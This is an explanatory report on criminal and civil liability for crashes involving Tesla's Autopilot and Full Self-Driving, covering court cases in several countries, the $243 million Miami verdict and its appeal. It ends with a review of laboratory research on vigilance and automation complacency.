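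The Swiss case is the hardest to classify. On March 17, 2016, a driver was heading toward Bern on the A1 motorway in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Workers had closed the fast lane, and a truck with a large signaling trailer stood in it behind a line of cones. Signs marked the closure 500 and 300 meters before the trailer. The Tesla hit the trailer at about 100 kilometers per hour. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to around 200,000 francs.

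The Regional Court of Emmental-Oberaargau convicted the driver of a gross traffic violation in November 2017, and he gave notice of appeal. Burnens's *Case Translation* (2020) provides an English version of the court's unusually detailed reasons.

The police and the prosecutor blamed the crash on his phone use. He had searched the web on his phone about 20 minutes before the crash and sent a WhatsApp message, which he later deleted, at 10:31:00. The crash happened at 10:32:57. The judge calculated that at 100 kilometers per hour, the car needed about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 meters, so it passed the first sign about 99 seconds after the message. The judge thought it likely that the man had kept using his phone or had been reading documents, but held that neither had been proved. The phone use led only to separate convictions for simple violations.

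The conviction for the crash itself therefore rests on the man's inattention, the cause of which was not established and did not matter. The judge reasoned that nobody paying even the slightest attention could have driven into a large, well-announced obstacle on a clear day without braking, and that the man must have been inattentive for at least 20 seconds. The judge accepted that a driver at a busy intersection, or in fog or darkness, might overlook something without being at fault.

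The driver's account changed. On the day of the crash, he told police that he had seen neither the signs nor the trailer, and that the car kept its own distance and would brake in an emergency. In court he said that a vehicle ahead had moved out of the lane at the last moment and left him no time to react. A report from Tesla's Swiss subsidiary supported him on this point, stating that the car had been following another vehicle until one or two seconds before the crash.

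The judge was skeptical of the report, which was undated and unsigned and mixed the car's data with warnings to drivers. The judge also noted that Tesla was not necessarily neutral, and believed the driver of the vehicle ahead, who testified that he had changed lanes in good time and that the Tesla had then overtaken him.

According to the same report, Autopilot had braked for about a second shortly before the crash and then stopped braking, and the collision warning sounded only on impact. A driver waiting for the car to alert him could not have avoided the crash. The report also said that the system may not brake for stationary vehicles.

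None of this helped the defendant. Under Swiss law, drivers must be in command of their vehicles at all times, and the judge held that they may not look away from the road even for a few seconds. An international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Switzerland had allowed the Tesla on its roads on that basis, so the person behind the wheel had the same duties as any other driver.

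The judge assumed that the man had trusted Autopilot, and wrote that this false confidence could not excuse him but had to be considered in sentencing. It seems to have made little difference, since the court imposed the same punishment as the prosecutor's order, a suspended penalty of 6,600 francs and fines of 1,650 and 300 francs.

NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution* identifies a case from Gardena, California, as the first felony prosecution in the United States over a fatal crash with a driver-assistance system. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot when his Tesla left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, a Tesla engineer testified that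 nobody had applied the brakes.

Aziz Riad, who faced more than seven years in prison, pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The judge gave him two years of probation, with up to four years in prison possible if he broke its terms, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. He also had to spend 90 days under house arrest and do community service, and later had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

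Because Aziz Riad took a plea, no jury had to decide what he had expected Autopilot to do, or whether that expectation was reasonable. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Lopez's widow blamed both him and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient. Fortune (2023) covered the restitution order that December and also reported that Tesla was recalling more than two million cars to fix a defective system for checking that drivers were paying attention. The recall followed a two-year federal investigation. It bears on whether Aziz Riad was the only person who could have prevented the crash, though it did not change what he had pleaded to.

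### A driver who may not have trusted the system

Drivers can easily claim after a crash that they trusted the system. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, who had been delivering food, told investigators that the car had been in Full Self-Driving mode, a more capable Level 2 system than Autopilot, and that he had "passed out," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

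The car's data was evidence against Butler. In preliminary findings, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged the system but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 miles per hour on a street with a 30 mph limit. Court documents add that he never braked, and that his searches had included "Tesla FSD too timid".

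Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter, which carries two to 20 years in Texas, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. This is a charge, not a ruling. If the prosecutors are right that Butler thought the system too cautious and took over from it, the case does not involve over-reliance. If he did lose consciousness with his foot on the pedal, he was not deliberately relying on the system either. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs.

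Pressing the accelerator may override only part of the system, though. According to the Marquette post, McGee had also pressed the accelerator, which in his car overrode Autopilot's speed control but left the automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warning working. The post leaves open whether Full Self-Driving responds in the same way. If it does, the question of why the car did not brake for a house would remain even if Butler were guilty of everything the prosecutors allege. Avila's family has sued both Butler and Tesla, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

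### What the drivers could have done

The limits of human attention are a reason to object to a ruling only if the driver had to watch a reliable machine closely to avoid the offense. This objection doesn't apply to the Uppsala case, because the man had no license and would have been driving illegally however closely he watched.

| Conduct | Where | What would have avoided the offense | Conflict with what people can do |
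|---|---|---|---|
| Driving drunk, leaving the seat or defeating the monitoring | China, Britain | A different decision before or during the trip | None |
| Falling asleep while sober | Sweden (E4), Japan | Not setting out tired, or stopping when drowsy | Little, unless sleep came without warning |
| Using or reaching for a phone | Netherlands, Arizona, Florida | Leaving the phone alone | Little, but more for someone paid to watch for hours |
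| Trusting a function that failed | Norway, California, Switzerland | Noticing a new speed limit, the end of a freeway or a closed lane | Some, and most in Switzerland |

Even in the last row, the drivers missed things that were large or lasted a while. A driver can notice that a freeway has ended without watching the road constantly. The Swiss driver missed two signs, a line of cones and a truck in about 20 seconds. The judge observed that other drivers passed the same site without trouble, but most of them were presumably steering their own cars, which is a different task from supervising a car that steers itself.

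The Swiss rule is much harsher than the outcome of the case. All drivers look away from the road for a few seconds at some point in a journey, with or without automation. If a court applied the rule to someone who glanced at a mirror just as the car steered into a barrier, it would be punishing a lapse that no driver can avoid. None of these courts did that, and none convicted an attentive driver who had no time to react, the clearest candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

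The evidence in the Swiss case came from the car, the phone, the police and the other driver, and no human-factors expert appeared. An expert could have helped the court decide whether a person who has supervised a car for 40 minutes can look straight at a trailer and fail to register it. If so, the inference from "he did not brake" to "he was not paying the slightest attention" is weaker than the judge thought. Carscoops' account of the Norwegian trial mentions no expert either, and the cases against Vasquez, Aziz Riad and Patel ended in pleas before anyone could present the research to a jury. Expert testimony would have made no difference in the drunk drivers' cases.

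Drivers can learn little from the penalties about how far to trust a system. McGee killed one person while reaching for his phone and paid $1,000. Aziz Riad killed two and got probation, and the man in Yokohama killed one and got a three-year sentence. The Norwegian driver harmed nobody and paid more than McGee did. Differences between countries and in what prosecutors chose to charge explain some of this variation. But a driver who read all of these rulings would learn that drivers are responsible, and almost nothing about when a particular system is likely to fail.

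## Civil cases that divide fault between driver and maker

George McGee's criminal penalty for the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon was a $1,000 fine. In the civil case over the same crash, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The civil trial was largely about whether Tesla should have let McGee use Autopilot on a county road, a question nobody had to decide in order to fine him.

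### The crash in Key Largo

McGee had bought his Model S early in 2019, thinking Autopilot would help on the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On April 25, according to Marquette Law School, he was trying to book a flight with American Airlines by phone when he dropped the phone and bent down for it.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom reviewed the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on ordinary roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 while the car continued to steer. A little over a minute before the crash, he received a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did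 not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which did not help McGee because he was looking at the floor.

McGee admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. He knew that Autopilot did not stop for stop signs, but he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

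When a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, a penalty known as a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have triggered another strikeout.

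Both sides could use this record. McGee looked reckless because he had ignored warnings for three months. But Tesla's own data showed that the warnings had not worked on him, and Tesla still gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### What went to the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and her injured companion, Dillon Angulo, made four claims against Tesla. Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that the other side cannot win on the evidence, and got it on two of them. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The claim of negligent misrepresentation failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. The claims of defective design and failure to warn went to the jury.

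Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Tesla therefore could not win just by proving that McGee had misused the car, since the misuse might have been foreseeable.

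The plaintiffs' main complaint was that drivers could switch Autopilot on in places where Tesla, in its manual, told them not to use it. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, already worked only on its intended roads. The NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. Tesla replied that under SAE's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use each feature. Tesla was right about SAE's scale, but the scale does not measure whether a restriction would have made the car safer. McGee's car already limited cruise control to 45 miles per hour off the highway, so it must have had some way to tell one kind of road from another.

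The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's driver monitoring did too little to keep drivers attentive. Alan Moore, one of their experts, thought that disabling the car's automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns would have prevented the crash. Bloom let them argue that the cruise control was defective as well.

The Swiss court that convicted a Tesla driver in 2017 heard from no human-factors expert. Bloom admitted testimony from one, Mary Cummings, who believed that Autopilot had left McGee complacent and confused about what his car could do. Her account was weakest on causation. Drivers looked at their phones long before Autopilot existed, and some drivers without it still run the stop sign at that junction. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and she conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee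 would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car.

Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility to reach a jury. Under Florida law, a cause of an injury need not be the only one or even the main one. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but expects the first mate to be able to take over.

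In the criminal cases, a driver's trust in the system was at best a weak excuse. In the Miami civil case, McGee's trust was evidence against Tesla because it suggested that Autopilot's design had led him to rely on it too much. His trust did not clear him, but it gave the jury a reason to hold Tesla responsible too.

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn people that driving without looking is dangerous, since everybody knows that. Bloom thought the question was whether everybody knows that it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. She found that a jury could doubt this, given Autopilot's name and the public statements of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Two days before the crash, Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of these statements, but the test is what a reasonable person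 would have understood. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

Tesla's on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom regarded them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual mentioned both, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a claim like this in Florida. The plaintiffs said the manual's electronic format made the warnings hard to find, and Bloom left that question to the jury.

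She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. To win them from a carmaker in Florida, a plaintiff must prove a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter." In February 2025 a state appeals court had refused to allow such a claim against Tesla over another Autopilot crash, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art and met every industry standard. Bloom pointed out that the appeals court had ruled at an earlier stage, with less evidence. The Miami plaintiffs could show that the NTSB had warned Tesla about unsuitable roads, that other makers had dealt with the problem and that Tesla could have done so too.

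### The verdict

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. It assigned the rest of the blame to McGee, who had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Insurance Journal reported that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla has to pay alone.

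Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). The verdict was far larger than that, but only because of the punitive damages. Tesla's share of the victims' losses is less than $60 million, so if the appeals court strikes out the punitive damages, refusing the offer will have saved Tesla money, apart from its legal costs.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." It also said hearing about Musk's statements had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

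In October 2025 the judge had also sanctioned Tesla for willful violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla told the plaintiffs did not exist. Victims depend heavily on the maker's data to prove a design defect, so a maker that withholds it can make the driver look like the only cause.

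### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, cites a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by what was technically known when the maker built the product. In 2019, few cars restricted their automation to certain roads, watched drivers with cameras or braked for objects outside the lane. A jury in 2025 may have forgotten how new these features were. Some also carry risks, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

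The Chamber's most important argument is that extra liability for cars with driver assistance, which it calls an "innovation tax", will lead makers to leave out technology that would save lives. The plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needs these features, not that every car does. Tesla might therefore have faced less liability if it had sold the Model S with no driver assistance.

This argument is weak on restricting Autopilot to highways. A car without Autopilot has nothing to restrict, and a maker that fears a similar verdict can add the restriction instead of removing the system, as General Motors did with Super Cruise. The argument is much better on emergency braking. The Chamber says no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash. If that is right, it would be perverse to penalize a maker whose automatic brakes handle some emergencies while sparing one whose cars have none.

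The Chamber's account of the crash makes McGee look more at fault than the pretrial evidence did. The Chamber says he was steering with one hand and had overridden every safety feature. But both sides had agreed that the car kept steering, and they disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled its emergency braking.

Before the trial, the victims argued that makers must guard against carelessness they can foresee, and that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. They said McGee's negligence could relieve Tesla of liability only if it was bizarre or extraordinary, and that being distracted by a phone was neither.

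The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief for Tesla on July 9, 2026, the same day as the Chamber. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Electrek reported that they mainly argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. If the court upholds the finding of liability, they want it to cancel or at least reduce the punitive damages.

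Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber and the three states would multiply only Tesla's share. The Chamber cites a 2023 tobacco case in which a jury had found the company half responsible, and Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the reduced award. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share, and that Tesla should owe none at all because the car met industry standards.

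| Possible result | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe | Total as a share of the victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.6 million | 188% |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | 0% |

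Under the cap that the three states propose as a fallback, Tesla would still pay more than the victims lost. Florida's legislature could change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit makers' liability for driving systems and allow punitive damages only in narrow circumstances died in committee in March 2026, but a senator could file it again.

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a curb on a city street while Autopilot was on. Tesla pointed out that its manual warned against using Autopilot on such streets, and the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterward that Tesla had made it clear the car did not drive itself.

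The other trial, Molander, concerned a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 miles per hour and hit a palm tree. The crash killed the owner, Micah Lee, and seriously injured his two passengers. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. Marquette Law School noted that Lee had been drinking. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

Hsu asked a jury to compensate her for a crash in a car she was supposed to be supervising, whereas Benavides Leon, in the Florida case, was standing beside a parked car. That difference cannot fully explain the outcomes, because Lee's passengers were not driving either, and they lost.

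The plaintiffs also made different claims about the cars. In both California cases they said the car had steered itself off course, so Tesla could answer that the car had not malfunctioned or that the driver should have corrected it. In Miami the plaintiffs could accept that Autopilot had steered as Tesla intended and still argue that Tesla should not have let McGee use it there. Bloom threw out the manufacturing defect claim, the kind that failed in Molander, before the Miami trial began.

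The evidence was different too. Neither side in the Miami trial denied that Autopilot had been at least partly on, and the plaintiffs could cite McGee's 23 strikeouts and years of Musk's statements. Three trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

Tesla has settled many other cases before a jury could decide them. On the eve of trial, it settled with the family of a driver named Huang, whose car hit a concrete highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. In September 2026 it settled a suit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). His Model S had hit a parked fire truck on a California highway at about 70 miles per hour in 2023, with Autopilot on, seriously injuring his brother in the passenger seat. Three months before that settlement, Tesla settled a case about a pedestrian's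 death that involved Full Self-Driving.

Mendoza's side could claim that he had believed what Tesla told him about his car. The Florida victims were bystanders, who usually cannot make that claim. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, with Musk's statements as possible evidence. The Chinese report attributes the settlement to this ruling. But Tesla settled 16 months later, after the Miami verdict, which may have influenced the settlement just as much.

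The terms of the Mendoza and Huang settlements are secret. Tesla presumably paid something in each, so the drivers' side did not bear the entire loss, but outsiders cannot work out each side's share.

### What a third of the fault is worth

The Miami jury put a third of the responsibility on the maker, even though the driver admitted fault, had ignored months of warnings and was using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road. The verdict is a counterexample to the starting premise of the argument against trustworthy AI, that courts place the whole loss on the user who trusted the system. Juries may well assign the maker a larger share when the driver has behaved better.

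The premise is closer to the truth when the injured person is the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) pointed out that a driver who sued Tesla and got the same division of fault would collect nothing in most states, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame for their own injuries. In a state without that rule, such as California, the driver would collect 33 percent of the damages. If McGee had hit a tree and injured only himself, he would have borne the whole loss in most states, even though Autopilot's flaws would have been the same.

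A maker choosing a design will also care more about the average share of losses it expects to pay than about any single verdict. In the earlier example, a maker would install a better driver monitor only if it expected to pay more than 10 percent of losses. Suppose victims win one case in ten and the maker pays nothing in the other nine. If the winners collect a third of their losses, the maker pays only about 3 percent of all losses and leaves the monitor out. If juries add punitive damages in the same proportion as in Miami, the average rises to about 19 percent and the maker installs it.

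The appeal over punitive damages could therefore affect future designs more than the maker's 33 percent share of fault does. But Florida requires proof of something close to manslaughter for punitive damages, so a maker that was merely careless would still pay only its share of the compensatory damages.

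## Laboratory experiments on watching a reliable machine

Mary Cummings, the human-factors expert in the Miami case, believed that Autopilot had left George McGee complacent. Opinions like hers draw on two lines of laboratory research. In the older one, people watching for rare signals without a machine's help missed more of them as time went on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In the newer one, a machine caught most of the faults, and people who had other work to do missed many of the rest, an effect called automation complacency.

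### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reason to try hard, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

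Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and a single pointer. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) reports that the pointer moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches, and people had to press a key when they saw a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred, according to *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022).

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev calls the early fall drastic, but people still saw most of the jumps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce curves from three laboratories. Observers caught about 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start and just over 50 to about 75 percent at the end, so they missed many signals before they had time to get tired or bored. In most later studies, the decline was complete after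 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also tested remedies. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. People who received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder improved sharply. Mackworth told others in advance to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference.

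Shalev thinks the phone message motivated people. Klein and Feltmate classify it as an interruption, and write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, a car that sounds a bell might help as much as one that tells the driver to concentrate.

### Why people get worse

Watching may be hard work. On this view, the watcher has to inspect every step of the pointer, and attention runs down faster than it can recover. That would explain why people do worse when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which leave them no safe moment to rest.

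The opposite explanation is that watching is so dull that the mind wanders. Caffeine reduces the decline, even in jumping spiders. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, as expected if variety keeps people alert. But when Jerison gave people three displays to watch, they got worse from the first signal onward.

People may also see as well as ever but become less willing to report what they see. Most start out expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare the signals are, they want to be surer before they press the key, so they don't report doubtful ones. Klein and Feltmate write that Craig found strong support for this account in 30 published studies.

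Misses alone cannot separate lost sensitivity from growing reluctance. Researchers also need to count false alarms, in which someone reports a signal that is not there. Signal detection theory turns the two rates into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of signals that a person reports, and F is the share of harmless events that the person reports as signals. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell signals from harmless events. The criterion, c, is higher when the person wants more evidence before reporting a signal.

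In an invented example, a watcher catches 84 percent of signals at first and 69 percent an hour later. At least three changes could cause that drop.

| Watcher | Signals caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| An hour later, more reluctant to report | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| An hour later, less able to tell signals apart | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
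| An hour later, not looking 18 percent of the time | 69% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

A watcher who has become reluctant to report raises fewer false alarms than before, while one who has lost sensitivity raises more. A watcher who sometimes looks away is harder to identify. They make no reports, correct or false, during a lapse, so they seem less sensitive and more reluctant even though they perform as well as ever while looking.

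The measures are also unreliable when people raise almost no false alarms, which is common in these experiments. The false-alarm rate can then hardly fall any further, so a growing reluctance to raise an alarm looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people keeping watch become less able to detect targets or only more reluctant to report them. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority, by a fairly large average of 0.73 on a standardized scale. Thomson and colleagues challenged this in 2016. They had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs as lures to provoke false alarms. Counting only responses to the targets and lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less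 sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature.

McCarley and Yamani used a different method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, more reluctance and more lapses. But Román-Caballero and colleagues applied that method to data from a large earlier study and found evidence of lapses where the original analysis had found lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think several mechanisms operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task, and that nobody should rule out a real loss of sensitivity.

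The answer affects how much a driver is to blame. Drivers can hardly help it if they can no longer pick out a trailer against the road, but a driver who half-notices the trailer and waits to see whether the car will deal with it has made a decision, however minor. A crash report will rarely show which happened.

### A machine that usually catches the fault

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment that, unlike the clock test, gave people a machine to trust. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults did three jobs at once. They kept a target centered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

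Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually the system detected the drift, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

The system caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

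After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating system caught more than 80 percent of its failures. Those with a constant system caught far fewer, and their detection stayed low through four half-hour sessions. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes but was in every block after that. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they practiced without automation.

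For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had used a constant system improved but never caught up with the others. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it, and that this idea becomes more fixed if the device keeps behaving the same way.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people in all. In one condition, people had nothing to do except supervise the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. People could therefore monitor the system, but they did it badly when they had other work and the machine's steady behavior gave them no particular reason to look.

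An assistance system leaves the driver with less to do, so a driver who only watches the road resembles the people who had only the gauges to monitor, and who did not become complacent. The vigilance decrement is more relevant to that driver, especially on a long, empty road. The complacency experiment better fits a driver who has taken up a second task, as McGee and Rafaela Vasquez had. But the people in the simulator had to do their other tasks, while McGee could have left his phone on the floor.

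### Better machines and worse monitors

Lisanne Bainbridge had described the difficulty ten years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When designers automate a process, they often keep the former operator to monitor it and take over if something goes wrong. The operator then gets little practice in the skills that a takeover requires. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) quotes Bainbridge's claim, for which she cited Mackworth, that keeping a good watch on a display where little changes is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being". "Impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's observers got worse without giving up altogether.

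Bainbridge's point implies, paradoxically, that the better a machine is, the worse people become at catching its failures. The 1992 experiment does not quite prove this, because people whose system always caught 14 faults did no worse than those whose system always caught 9, a result that surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. Within that range, the system's constancy, rather than its quality, made people worse at catching failures.

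Better evidence comes from experiments without automation, where people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2 to 36 percent. People caught more of the targets when targets were common, but they also raised more false alarms, so some of the difference came from their greater willingness to report one. A very good machine rarely fails and behaves the same way nearly all the time, so its user faces both conditions that made people in the laboratory miss signals.

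A person who monitors a machine less well can still get a safer result if the machine is more reliable. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur. One system catches 900 of them, and its user catches 80 of the remaining 100, so 20 get through. A better system catches 990, and its user catches only 3 of the remaining 10, so 7 get through. If a court looked only at the users' records, it would see that the first user missed 20 percent of the remaining faults and the second missed 70 percent, and it might well think the second user more careless.

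The gain disappears if the machine stops working altogether. When it did so in the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, people and computer together did markedly worse in the constant condition than in the alternating one. The researchers thought the same could happen with systems between 99 and 100 percent reliable, though they had not tested any.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that is right, telling drivers in an owner's manual to stay alert will not do much to keep them attentive.

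Training with frequent failures may prepare drivers better than ordinary practice. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first watch for frequent signals do better afterward, even when the signals become rare. A simulator could give drivers many failures to catch before they met a real one, whereas ordinary use of a reliable car gives them months of practice in which nothing goes wrong.

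### Is checking less often a mistake?

In 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide attention among them, and should look less often at whatever seldom fails. Someone who did this perfectly would still miss some failures. Parasuraman's team measured whether people caught the faults and how fast they responded, which does not show how often they looked or how often they should have.

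The more reliable a machine is, the more often a person has to check it for each fault they catch. Each fault in the 1992 experiment lasted ten seconds, so a person had to look at the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, to be sure of catching every one. That worked out to about nine looks per fault when the system missed seven faults in a block, and 30 when it missed two. If the system missed only one fault in 100 hours, the person would have to look 36,000 times to be sure of catching it, and each look would take attention away from the joystick and the fuel.

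This is a good objection, but it does not explain the 1992 results very well. The alternating system missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, while the constant systems missed two or seven. If people had looked more often at systems that failed more often, those with the alternating system should have scored between the two constant groups, but they did better than both. Even people whose system missed seven faults in every block missed most of the faults a more watchful person would have caught. Moray and Inagaki could reply that an unpredictable system is worth checking more often because its user cannot be sure how well it is working at the moment. That may be so, but neglecting a system that predictably misses seven faults every ten minutes would still not be sensible.

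The objection is also weaker for cars. A driver supervising an assistance system usually has nothing more important to look at than the road, and failing to look may kill someone. Even if the car needs help only once in 100 hours, keeping watch is reasonable for the driver and for everyone else on the road, though a driver who has never seen the car fail may disagree.

### From the laboratory to the road

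Few real jobs resemble Mackworth's clock test. Cabrall and colleagues listed 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent background events and long duration, and looked for them in 69 tasks from driving research. In tasks that were part of normal driving, an average of only 36 percent of the features were definitely present. The best match had 12 of the 18. The gap may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the driving researchers had not reported enough to tell whether another 46 percent of the features were present. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to apply a figure from Mackworth's test directly to a driver.

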